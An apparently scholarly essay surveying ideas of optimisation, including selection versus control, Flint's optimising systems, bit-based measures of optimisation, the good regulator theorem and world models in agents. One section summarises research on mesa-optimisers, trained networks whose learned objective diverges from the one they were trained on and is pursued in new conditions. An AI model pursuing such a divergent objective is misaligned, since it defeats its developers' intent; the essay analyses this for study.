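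A heating example shows what feedback can and can't repair. A room is at 10 degrees and should be at 20. The heating program assumes that an hour of heating adds 1 degree, but in fact it adds 0.8. A plan made once, in the model, runs the heating for ten hours and leaves the room at 18. A controller that then measures the room and plans again with the same wrong figure will reach 19.6 after two more hours, and 19.92 soon after that. In general each round multiplies the remaining error by

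1 − (actual effect / assumed effect)

which is 0.2 here. Wentworth had this kind of tolerance in mind when he noted that many feedback controllers work well with a model that isn't quite right.

The same rule fails if the actual effect is more than twice the assumed one. At 2.5 degrees an hour, the first round overshoots by 15 degrees, and if the machine can cool as strongly as it heats, the next undershoots by 22.5. More frequent measurements would prevent this, but they wouldn't help if the thermometer read 2 degrees high, because the controller would still hold the room at 18. Some mistakes also can't be corrected later, such as letting the pipes freeze. Feedback therefore protects a controller against wrong assumptions about the effects of its actions, as long as its measurements are accurate and its early mistakes are reversible.

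Vojta Kovařík, in *Control vs Selection*, tentatively applied the contrast to whole societies. One can build a house by comparing blueprints and building only the best, or by starting construction and changing things along the way. Kovařík suspected that civilisation changes mostly in the second way and has no good mechanism for the first, which would be a handicap if the arrival of human-level AI requires getting things right in advance. He also asked how this idea differed from ordinary iterative design. A reader compared it to the contrast between communities that grow organically and states that plan them from the centre. If the comparison is fair, the first way has a risk too, because a state that picks the best plan on paper is vulnerable to anything the plan leaves out.

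### Selected for an outcome or guided by a prediction

*Optimisation*, which Raymond Douglas published in May 2026, draws a different distinction, between selected and predictive behaviour. Bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic show selected behaviour, while a hacker looking for a way into a secure system shows predictive behaviour. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* had earlier made a similar distinction, between judging actions by their actual consequences and searching through the consequences a model predicts.

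Douglas claims that people who mistake one kind of search for the other make three errors. They expect selected behaviour to carry over to new conditions better than it does. They assume that somebody or something intends the result, as when political extremists see that institutions work against them and infer that a group designed them that way. They also underestimate how much searching has already been done, because they can't see any thinking. Douglas's example is traditional ways of preparing food, which people kept because they worked, often without knowing why. He recommends estimating how much optimisation has gone into a tradition before scrapping it.

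Predictive optimisers generalise only within some world model, so a hacker with a wrong picture of the system will fail too. One commenter guessed that selection produces predictors when conditions are too complicated and variable for fixed habits, and that these predictors then make the local adjustments. Douglas's list includes mixed cases, such as people breeding dogs, and he holds that every predictive optimiser arose from a selective one. Prediction can also lead to selection, as when someone sets up an art contest because they predict it will turn up good art. The artists who enter then try to predict what will win.

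Gradient descent, which has no pool of candidates, is the most disputed entry on the selective side. A commenter who defended the classification pointed to the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. If a variant makes up a share p of the population and has fitness f, then

rate of change of p = p × (f − average fitness)

When the fitnesses are fixed, a population that follows this rule moves up the slope of average fitness, given a suitable measure of distance between populations. The average rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. If two variants with fitnesses 1.0 and 1.2 have equal shares of the population, the variance is 0.01, so average fitness starts at 1.1 and initially rises at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time.

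Gradient descent does have a mathematical link to selection, but the link is to a change in the make-up of a population. Once one variant has taken over, selection stops because the variance is zero, and it resumes only when a mutation supplies a new variant. Gradient descent has only one candidate from the start, yet it continues as long as there is a slope.

Another commenter objected that evolution strategies, a training method closer to natural selection, had reportedly behaved differently from gradient descent on a language model. Such methods make random changes to the weights, score the results and move towards the changes that did well. If the changes are small, the step is nearly the same as in gradient descent, but larger changes can produce a different step. For a single weight w with an error of w⁴, the slope at w = 1 is 4. Testing the points 0.1 to either side gives an estimated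 slope of 4.04. Testing the points 1 to either side gives 8, because the estimate now depends on a wider region.

A third suggestion was that training strengthens useful circuits already present in the random starting weights. That would make it much more like selection, but the commenter's supporting claim, that most weights end up at zero, was challenged as probably false. The defenders' strongest point for Douglas's purposes is that neither process looks ahead. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current weights, and nothing in the procedure predicts how the finished network will behave in unfamiliar conditions. His warning about generalisation can stand even if "selective" is a poor name for the method.

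In another reply, a reader questioned the division itself, asking whether prediction is just selection inside the predictor, which considers several hypotheses and keeps those that fit best. A second reader answered that a predictive optimiser may well have selective parts, but is defined by having beliefs about the outside world among its parts. This answer seems right. A planner may try out and discard plans much as evolution discards organisms, but it discards them for their predicted results, before carrying them out. Prediction also doesn't always involve comparing candidates. If Demski was right about the guided missile, it uses a formula to calculate where its target will be.

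### Three divisions of the same objects

The three divisions classify evolution, the thermostat and the chess program as follows:

| | Demski | Wentworth | Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution in the wild | selection | in the territory | selective |
| Thermostat | control | in the territory | predictive, through its designer |
| Chess program | control, by means of selection | in a map | predictive |

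Each division pairs the objects differently. Demski groups evolution with the search inside the chess program because both try many variants. Wentworth groups evolution with the thermostat because both work on the world directly. Douglas groups the thermostat with the chess program, but only because he says in a footnote that anything crafted by a predicting entity counts as guided by predictions.

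That footnote fits badly with the rest of his account, because his claims about intent and generalisation are true of the engineer who designed the thermostat but not of the thermostat itself. The engineer intended a warm room and could have adapted the design to a new building. The thermostat has no intentions, and it will let the room go cold if somebody puts a lamp beside it. Without the footnote, however, a thermostat that an engineer designed at the first attempt would be neither selective nor predictive.

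Evolution is also hard to classify because the answer depends on the timescale. *I used to define “agent” as “both a searcher and a controller”* describes evolution as searching by repeated control, and humans as controlling by repeated search. Over a few generations, evolution acts on the organisms that exist and can't go back. Over millions of years, it is easier to ignore the separate steps and treat the surviving organisms as the options evolution selected.

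## Recognising an optimiser by its structure or by its effects

Demski, Wentworth and Douglas all sorted optimisers into kinds, which assumes that an observer can recognise an optimiser. One way to recognise one is to look inside an object for a search process. Another is to disturb the object's surroundings and see whether the same result still occurs. Some people think neither test can settle whether an object is an optimiser, because the word describes how an observer analyses the object.

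### Looking for a search inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its structure, as a system that searches internally, guided by an explicitly represented objective. It is the paper version of the essay series that Demski answered. Under this definition, producing good results doesn't make a system an optimiser. An image classifier, like a bottle cap, usually serves a purpose without having a goal. Training has adjusted the classifier to make few errors, but it doesn't generally search for anything.

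*Risks from Learned Optimization* is mainly about training that produces a network with a search of its own. It calls the training algorithm the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. The base objective is the score that training improves, and the mesa-objective is the score the network uses in its own search. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective comes out of training, so the two can differ. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The network might learn to look for doors or to look for red things. Nobody could tell which from its behaviour until they tested it in a maze where the door was blue and some other object was red.

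Hubinger and colleagues also define a system's behavioural objective as the goal that a perfect method of inferring goals would recover from the system's behaviour. Every object has one, if only trivially. For example, a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective "score 1 for doing what this bottle cap does, and 0 for anything else", but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict anything.

One of the authors explained in a reply to Demski why the definition requires search. Given an unfamiliar input, a selector will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. A selector should therefore pursue the same objective in new conditions, which makes a wrong objective dangerous. The author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument, since a system might behave coherently over a very wide range of conditions without any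 selection. He also thought a definition based purely on behaviour would be better, because behaviour is what causes harm, but he and his co-authors hadn't managed to find one.

His doubt seems justified. An ordinary thermostat adjusts to a cold night, an open window or a room full of people without representing any of them, while a search can fail on new inputs if its model of them is wrong. The paper concedes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

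The author also left controllers out because counting them as optimisers would make it hard to talk about trained agents that aren't optimisers. Reinforcement learning produces agents that act step by step, so every agent it produces is in a controller's position.

"Search" is also hard to define. Demski asked whether a fairly complex algorithm such as the fast Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies, should count as search. Simpler programs raise the same problem. One program might find the lowest point of (x − 3)² by trying many values of x and keeping the best. Another might work out that the slope is 2(x − 3), set it to zero and return 3. Only the first clearly searches, yet both return the right answer and would do so for any other curve of this shape.

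A reader of *Selection vs Control* made this point more generally. A robot built on one mental strategy can emulate a robot built on another, so it is unclear how much structure reveals about behaviour. The reader acknowledged, however, that some structures are more efficient than others. If computing time is short, a program that can only emulate a search may not finish it.

Efficiency matters for safety too. Demski imagined engineers preventing mesa-optimisers by limiting the processing power available for internal search. A network that worked like his guided missile might get past the limit, because steering by a formula needs little computation.

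### Disturbing the surroundings

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defined an optimising system without referring to its internal structure. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on, so nobody has to say which part is the optimiser.

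A ball in a bowl is an optimising system. The target is the ball at rest at the bottom, and the basin contains every position inside the bowl. If somebody flicks the ball, it rolls back unless it goes over the rim. A room with a heater and a thermostat is also an optimising system. The target is a narrow range of temperatures, and the basin contains every temperature from which the heater can bring the room back. The room can return to the target range after somebody opens a window, but not after somebody cuts the heater's wire. Neither the ball nor the thermostat compares options, so neither is an optimiser under the structural definition.

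Flint's simplest computer example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly moves the estimate a little way down the slope of (x² − 2)². If somebody changes the estimate to 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The program as written doesn't work from every starting number, although Flint writes that it does. A starting estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, where the function is just as low, and at 30 the steps are so large that the estimate diverges. The basin is therefore limited, as in the bowl example, but it is still far wider than the target.

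Some systems settle down or keep going without meeting the definition. Billiard balls come to rest, but if somebody moves one while they are rolling, they come to rest somewhere else. A satellite nudged into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but water outside has no tendency to go back in, so the target is no smaller than the basin.

Flint describes optimising systems by three properties:

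- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A robot that carries the ball to the bottom of a valley makes the system more robust, because it can lift the ball over a barrier. It also adds weaknesses, since one wrong bit in its memory may disable it.
- Duality is how far an observer can separate what does the optimising from what it acts on. It is easy to separate a robot from the vase it moves. A tree doesn't divide in this way, although it can regrow from a stump.
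- Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. A few altered bits can send the robot's vase to a different shelf, while no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place. A thermostat does well here, because somebody only has to turn the dial.

This view also deals with a puzzle from Daniel Filan, who had raised the bottle cap problem. He asks whether a liver is an optimiser with the objective of making money, since a person working to make money would fail without one. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

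The definition still depends on how an observer describes the system. One commenter argued that a bottle cap is a kind of controller after all, because it pushes back in proportion to the pressure inside the bottle until it breaks. The cap isn't part of an optimising system if the states are positions of water molecules, but it arguably is if they are shapes of the cap, because a slightly bent cap springs back.

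The definition also covers many things that few people would call optimisation. *Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, treats simple attractors such as the ball's resting place as "boring" optimisation. People usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive, and a ball at the bottom of a bowl is neither. Flint can partly answer this by appealing to robustness, since the ball overcomes far fewer obstacles than the robot does. But robustness is a matter of degree and gives no cut-off.

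### Searches that optimise nothing outside themselves

In his review of Demski's post, Adam Shimi set aside control and contrasted internal search with Flint's optimising systems. He claimed that internal optimisers are a subset of optimising systems. On this view, anything that searches also pushes something towards a target, but many things, like the ball, reach a target without searching.

Another reader objected that a search takes place within a world model, and if the model is wrong, the search may not optimise anything outside it. Suppose a program searches for the heating schedule that will bring a room from 15 degrees to 20, but an electrician has swapped the wires for heating and cooling. The program runs the best schedule according to its model, and the room cools to 10. It measures again, schedules twice as much heat, and cools the room to 0. The shortfall doubles each time, from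 5 degrees to 10 to 20.

Shimi replied that the search still reliably moves the computer's memory towards a state that contains the best schedule, so the computer is an optimising system even though the room isn't. The reader accepted this as a case of redrawing the system's boundary. Redrawing it keeps the claim true but removes most of its interest, since people who worry about a powerful optimiser are worried about what it does to the room.

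Even inside the computer, the claim has exceptions. The reader mentioned programs that solve for the best answer by algebra, without improving an estimate step by step. Shimi thought the computer's initial state could serve as the starting point, but the reader answered that Flint's target states have to be among the possible starting states. A simpler exception is a program that goes through a list once and stores the best option so far. This program certainly searches, but it lacks the resistance to disturbance that Flint's square-root program has. If somebody replaces the stored option with a poor one just before the end, the program outputs the poor one, because it never rechecks earlier options.

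### Selection and control as two kinds of analysis

At the end of *Selection vs Control*, Demski suggested that the two terms might classify ways of analysing objects rather than the objects themselves. Calling something a selection process describes much of its internal structure, which must include options, trials and some kind of evaluation, while calling it a control process describes only how effective it is at what it does. An observer can analyse the same object either way. Engineers look at a training algorithm from the outside when they ask how well the finished network performs on new data. Decision theorists look inside a controller when they try to identify its beliefs, goals and plans, or imagine what those would be if it had any.

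Understanding the chess program requires both views, because it is a controller with a search inside it. A *Risks* co-author endorsed Demski's suggestion and loosely connected it with the paper's own terms. Someone who looks for a mesa-objective takes the selection view of a network, while someone who infers a behavioural objective takes the control view. Demski said he was still somewhat confused about the whole issue, especially how decision theory can apply to things in the world.

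Several readers extended the idea using Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. A tree behaves as if it were trying to soak up sunlight, and we can use that description to predict how it will grow whether or not anything in the tree performs a search. One reader argued that recognising a mesa-optimiser always means taking this stance. A trained network's neurons have no labels that mark out a world model or a planning algorithm, and the same neurons may fit several useful descriptions. The question would then be when treating the network as an optimiser becomes useful for predicting its behaviour.

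jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, concludes that no fact independent of an observer settles whether a system is an agent. A commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, replied that this is true of whether anything "is" anything. If so, it is no special reason to doubt that agents exist. Chairs depend on observers in the same way, and people still agree about most chairs.

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Optimization* also opens with a stance, calling optimisation "a viewpoint we take on a process". The viewpoint is useful when we can easily predict an outcome by supposing that something has forced it towards a target. People who play chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict that he will win, though they can't predict his moves. The tree would count as an optimiser under this viewpoint alone, but the entry also requires search, which would probably exclude it.

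On the stance view, some descriptions are still better than others. Treating Carlsen as someone who wants to win yields predictions that nobody could work out from the physics of his brain, whereas treating a ball as wanting to reach the bottom of a bowl adds nothing to ordinary mechanics. The stance is less useful for the maze, because "it wants doors" and "it wants red things" predict the training behaviour equally well, and there is no way to choose between them from the stance alone before the first blue door appears. If the network does contain a search, examining the search's objective might settle the question in advance, which is a good reason to keep studying the network's internals.

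### Choosing the baseline

A measure would make optimisation a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. But the usual formula for optimisation power depends on a baseline probability for each option, which somebody has to choose even for a selection process, where the options are given. Ten heads count as 10 bits if the coins are fair, but only 7.4 if each coin lands heads 60% of the time.

For a controller, an observer has to imagine the alternatives. Divide the possible temperatures of a room into 20 bands, and suppose that a thermostat keeps the room within 2 of them. If the room would otherwise be equally likely to end up in any band, the result is worth

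−log₂(2/20) ≈ 3.3 bits

Now take as the baseline the same heater left on all the time, and suppose that this would put the room in the two target bands a quarter of the time. The result is then worth

−log₂(1/4) = 2 bits

The temperature is the same in both cases. The 3.3 bits measure the effect of the heater and the thermostat together, and the 2 bits measure only what the thermostat adds by switching the heater on and off. Either figure is legitimate if the writer states what it is compared with.

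A controller also has to do well over time, which makes the baseline harder to choose. Suppose the thermostat keeps the room in the target bands at ten hourly checks. If an unheated room had a 0.1 probability of being on target at each check, independently of the others, the total would be 33 bits. But room temperature changes slowly. If an unheated room that was on target had an 80% chance of still being there an hour later, the probability of ten successes would be 0.1 × 0.8⁹, and the total would be only about 6.2 bits. Dovetail uses "optimisation power" for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

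Such a total needs a probability for each whole path. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers what is possible with only a ranking of states. A ranking lets an observer pick out the worst or median state on a path, for example, but not add the states up. The observer then has to choose which state represents the path, and that choice is as unconstrained as the choice of baseline. If the worst state is chosen, an agent gets credit only for preventing decline.

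Demski later pointed out a difficulty with Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. If the friend has three choices at each of six junctions and only one route leads to the airport, a random driver would get there once in 729 trips, so the arrival counts as about 9.5 bits of optimisation. But Yudkowsky expects to arrive, and if he is 99% sure of it, the arrival counts as only about 0.01 bits by his own probabilities. To get the larger figure, he has to ignore the friend's competence while keeping what he knows about the roads and the car. He can only do that if he already knows where the agent is, so the measure is useful for checking a suspected optimiser but not for finding one.

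Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued about the same problem. One objected that an observer who knew everything about an agent would never be surprised by its success, so nothing would count as an optimiser. Another replied that the probability is always conditional on there being no optimiser, whatever the observer believes. The reply is correct about the definition, but the airport example shows that this condition can be hard to apply.

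Another reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by the agent's own standards and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first can score vastly more bits, which looks absurd if the measure is supposed to show how hard the agent had to work. Most of the gap disappears if the baseline is instead an unoptimised agent that presses one of the two buttons at random. The best world is then worth 1 bit and the taco none. The reader also noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and concluded that finding the right baseline is basically the whole problem.

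### Making the size of the gain count

To take account of utilities as well as rankings, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tried a candidate measure based on an idea of Wentworth's. It turns each utility u into a probability proportional to 2ᵘ and counts bits using those probabilities. An action's extra bits then exactly equal its extra expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the extra bits, even though the agent's preferences stay the same.

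A sequel in August 2023 showed why this kind of search is difficult. It listed six conditions for a measure that compares an action with a baseline:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- So does adding a constant to them.
- The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its baseline level.
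- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- An agent that chooses between two actions at random gets the average of their scores, weighted by how often it chooses each.

The sequel proved that any measure satisfying all six is just expected utility on a new scale, with the baseline at zero. One such measure is

(expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

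where x₁ and x₂ are two fixed outcomes. The authors had also wanted a measure that would yield new insights, as measures of information do, and this one tells nobody more than the utilities did.

Yudkowsky's measure does not meet all of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not apply to it. Take three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely in the baseline. One action always yields 3, and another yields 0 or 4 with equal probability. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2. But it averages only 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages 0.79 because the outcome with utility 4 is worth 1.58 bits. An agent that tried to maximise its bits would therefore choose the gamble, despite its lower expected utility.

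Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about averages. On his proposal, an action's optimisation is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would do at least as well. An agent that rearranges the furniture while it warms a room gets no extra credit. The sequel measures the disturbance between a baseline p and an alternative q by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

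D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x))

If a thermostat raises the probability of a good temperature from 10% to 90%, and we consider only whether the temperature is good, the disturbance is about 2.5 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives an average of 3.0 bits. The order of the two distributions matters in extreme cases. With the baseline p first, as in the sequel, a thermostat that never fails scores infinity, because the distribution with the thermostat, q, gives zero probability to outcomes that are possible under p. With the order reversed, it scores 3.3 bits.

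One reader asked why a measure of optimisation should follow expected utility. For somebody who wants money, a menial job might pay more than robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it. The job would then have the higher expected utility, but the robbery might well take more optimisation. One author replied that the objection was reasonable and that the aim had been to credit only useful optimisation. The disagreement suggests that people want one number to measure both how difficult an achievement is and how much it is worth to the agent. Difficulty and value rank the options differently in the robbery and two-button examples, so no single number can rank them by both.

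*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Its measure can test behaviour against one known utility function or a class of them, so an observer doesn't need to know the objective beforehand. This helps with Demski's complaint that nobody can be sure which objective a controller has. The paper's experiments are preliminary.

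### What physics charges for optimisation

Another problem with Flint's definition is that it describes optimising systems as closed. Under reversible physical laws, two different exact states of a closed system can never become the same exact state. A ball that lost all trace of where it started would break this rule, but a real ball warms the bowl slightly, and the trace survives in the motion of the bowl's atoms. Flint anticipated a related objection, that every closed system eventually decays into disorder, and suggested assuming an outside power source or a time limit. An outside power source helps here too, because the system is then no longer closed.

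In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025), Daniel C asked where the lost information can go. Suppose an agent moves an object to a chosen place from any of eight equally likely starting places. This removes 3 bits of entropy, or uncertainty, from the object, but the world's total entropy can't fall.

The agent can release the entropy into the environment as waste heat or store it in its own memory, as Maxwell's demon does in a thought experiment. The demon opens a small door to let gas particles through in one direction only, until they are all on the right side of a box. A particle's final position doesn't show whether it started on the right or came through the door, so the demon's memory has to record which happened.

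The last option is to use information the agent already has. If the agent's memory contains a 3-bit record of the object's position, the memory and the object together have 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits of entropy, because the record duplicates the position. The agent can use the record to move the object to the chosen place. The object's entropy then falls to 0 while the memory still holds 3 bits, so the total is unchanged. An accurate world model is therefore a physical resource for optimisation, though the agent will usually have used another resource to get it when it made the measurement.

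On the standard definitions, entropy depends on a probability distribution, which raises the baseline problem again. Daniel C finds it odd that a demon's capacity to sort gas should depend on what an onlooker believes about the demon's memory. Daniel C has been working with Ebtekar, whose paper with Hutter, *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023), defines entropy without reference to an onlooker's beliefs. The paper builds on the mathematician Péter Gács's idea of using computation to measure the information in a single physical state. In the simplest case, the entropy of a state is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it.

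Suppose the demon has 1,000 memory cells and has filled 600 of them. If the record alternates between left and right, a short program can reproduce it, and the demon can free nearly all 600 cells for more sorting, but if the record has no pattern, it can free none. How much more the demon can sort therefore depends on the record itself, not on what anyone believes about it. The length of the shortest program varies somewhat with the choice of computer, but Daniel C cites an argument that the effect is small for realistic choices. A bigger practical obstacle is that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every state.

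One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* hoped that this kind of entropy could replace the baseline. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, and this difference depends only on the water. But ice also forms on ponds in winter without anyone trying to make it, so an observer still has to know how warm the kitchen is to tell whether a freezer produced an ice cube.

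## Whether good control requires a model or a search

Demski described pure control as what is left of search when nobody can score the options any more. In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, a reader who worked on control systems told him that this was backwards. The reader argued that people search when they can't work out the answer, and use control theory once they can. Whether a good controller needs a world model is a separate question, and the reader's two main examples support different answers to it.

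### Search as a fallback

The simpler example was a hot tub at 60°F whose owner wants it at 102°F. If the heater can be on or off in each minute of an hour, there are 2⁶⁰ schedules, or about 10¹⁸. Nobody has to compare them, because none beats keeping the heater on while the water is too cold and off while it is too hot. This rule requires no search or prediction, but it depends on the objective being simple. If electricity were cheaper at night and the owner only wanted to bathe at seven, some schedules would beat the rule, and someone would have to find one or derive a better rule.

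The other example was the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of something from noisy sensors. Suppose a model of the tub predicts 80°F with a standard error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a standard error of 1 degree reads 84°F. The filter moves the prediction towards the reading by a fraction g of the difference, where

g = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of reading) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

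The estimate is therefore 83.2°F. Somebody who didn't know the formula could also arrive at 0.8 by trying many values of g and keeping the one with the smallest expected squared error, 4(1 − g)² + g², but this would take much more work. The filter uses a model to make the prediction, but it doesn't need to search.

The reader compared the two approaches to two ways of finding the area under a curve. Ten trapezoids give 0.335 for the area under x² between 0 and 1, while calculus gives exactly 1/3. The reader didn't claim that engineers should always do the calculus, and gave the example of an actuator at work that had been overshooting the day before. Analysing it would have been tedious and easy to get wrong, but changing the settings until it worked well took about two minutes.

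Demski replied that the reader put too much weight on search as a way of dealing with unknowns. Search works best with a good model, and the extreme case is chess, where the rules are fully known and nothing is random or hidden. Someone who knows little about a situation can't design an optimal controller or set up a good search for it. The reader answered that people who search through simulated outcomes are still uncertain about how to do the mathematics.

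These positions are compatible, because a player can know all the rules of a game without knowing what follows from them. Nim, like chess, has no chance and no hidden information. Players take turns to remove any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation with the heap sizes in binary gives a winning move whenever there is one. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1. A program that uses this calculation never has to look ahead. Nobody has found anything like it for chess, so chess programs search. Even when a controller knows the rules perfectly, how much it has to search depends on how much somebody has already worked out.

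The examples so far cover all four combinations of model and search:

| | Searches | Does not search |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a world model | chess program | missile guidance with a Kalman filter |
| Uses no world model | tuning an actuator by trial and error | hot-tub thermostat |

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were accurate, good control would require a model, and the thermostat would be in the wrong row of the table. In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that achieves this minimum without needless randomness always gives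 the same response to the same state. They interpreted this mapping from states to responses as a model.

The matching can be trivial. Suppose a machine can be in any of four states and has a reset button that returns it to the first. A regulator that always presses the button makes the outcome perfectly predictable and uses no randomness. It therefore counts as a model of the machine, even though it does the same thing in every state. Richens, Abel and colleagues make this criticism in *General agents contain world models* (2025) and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

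Wentworth had raised a related problem. The theorem implies that an optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then responds to it, but equivalent devices can work differently inside. For example, a metal strip that breaks a circuit by bending as it warms is equivalent to a device that measures the temperature, stores the number and compares it with a target, even though the strip doesn't store a temperature.

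The theorem's standard for regulation also doesn't depend on which outcome the regulator produces, so a tub that stays at exactly 40°F counts as just as well regulated as one that stays at 102°F. This objection is less serious, because one can build the goal into the outcome. For example, one can attach a random label to every result, chosen from 2 labels for a good result and 8 for a bad one. The label then has 1 bit of uncertainty after a good result and 3 bits after a bad one, so a regulator that lowers the average uncertainty also gets better results.

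Wentworth repaired the theorem by considering a regulator that receives information early, has to store it in a limited memory, and only later learns which task it faces. Suppose the walker with the umbrella reads a detailed forecast in the morning and can keep only a short note until she leaves at noon. If she already knows that she should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half, the note can be a single yes or no. But if she finds out only at noon how much she minds getting wet, the threshold might be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the note has to contain the probability itself. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the smallest memory that allows the best choice in all of them must hold a probability for each state of the system.

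### How much control a bit of information allows

The good regulator theorem applies only to perfect regulators. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a bound, set out in a 2004 paper, that applies to imperfect ones too. Let X be the state of the world before the controller acts, A its action and Y the state afterwards. A blind controller is one whose action is independent of X, though it may be random. For any controller,

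H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

Here H is entropy in bits, and B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X; A) is the mutual information between state and action, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the starting state an observer would lose by learning the action.

A turntable is equally likely to point north, east, south or west, so its position has 2 bits of entropy. The controller can turn it by any number of quarter turns. Every such turn is reversible, so a blind turn cannot reduce the entropy, and B is 0. If the controller also has a one-bit sensor that shows whether the turntable points north or east rather than south or west, it can make a half turn when the turntable points south or west and otherwise do nothing. The turntable then always ends up pointing north or east, which leaves 1 bit of entropy. The controller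 has used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy, the most the bound allows. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, both the information and the entropy reduction fall to about 0.53 bits.

Information about the starting position doesn't guarantee any reduction in entropy. Suppose the sensor instead shows whether the turntable lies on the north–south line or the east–west line, and the controller makes a half turn in the second case. Its action still carries 1 bit about the starting position, but east and west change places, so both bits of entropy remain. A quarter turn in that case would have reduced the entropy to 1 bit.

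If the world has irreversible actions, a controller can also reduce entropy without any information. Earplugs reduce noise without detecting it, whereas noise-cancelling headphones need information about the incoming sound to produce its inverse. In a world with a reset button, B can be as large as the entropy of the whole system, so we can't infer from the bound whether the controller had any information.

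The definition of B also matters in less extreme cases. Suppose a machine has ten two-way switches in random positions and a lock that is equally likely to be red or blue, which makes 11 bits of entropy. The key of the right colour resets all the switches, and the wrong key does nothing. Someone who inserts the red key without looking leaves 6 bits: 1 for the colour of the lock and an average of 5 for the switches, which stay random half the time. Someone who looks at the lock and picks the matching key leaves only 1 bit. One bit of observation has therefore increased the reduction from 5 bits to 10. The bound still holds because B is 10, the reduction the red key would achieve blindly if the lock were certain to be red. But an observer who saw the 10-bit reduction couldn't use the bound to conclude that anyone had looked at the lock.

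Even where the bound requires a controller to have information, that information is about the current state of the world, and a single wire from the turntable's sensor to its motor can carry it. A world model for planning also has to predict what each action would do. The engineer who connected the wire knew that a half turn takes south to north, but nothing in the turntable has to represent this.

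### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues asked when an agent must have learned how its actions change the world, and concluded that it depends on how many different goals the agent can achieve. They were responding in part to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

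*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example that shows why the goals matter. Five positions lie in a row, and an agent can try to move left or right. Each attempt may fail and leave the agent where it was. At either end, a successful move outwards takes it to the middle. If the goal is to be in the middle at some point, the agent can head inwards, or go to the nearer end and move outwards. Either way it is certain to succeed eventually, so it doesn't need to know how often moves fail. If the goal is instead to reach either end and then be in the middle on the next step, an agent that starts in the middle and always goes in one direction succeeds with the probability that a move in that direction works. The best agent has to pick the more reliable direction, but it doesn't need to know either probability.

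Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a move to the right from the middle works with probability 0.7. The agent must attempt this move ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that at most k attempts work or that more than k do. For k = 6, the chances are 35% and 65%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 6". For k = 7, they are 62% and 38%, so it chooses "at most 7". An observer who tests every k from 0 to 10 sees the agent switch at 7 and can infer that the probability is close to 0.7. More attempts give a more precise estimate. The observer can repeat this for every state and action to build a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone.

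The theorem covers agents that do nearly as well as possible. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, and n is their depth. For a transition with true probability p, the error of the observer's estimate is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

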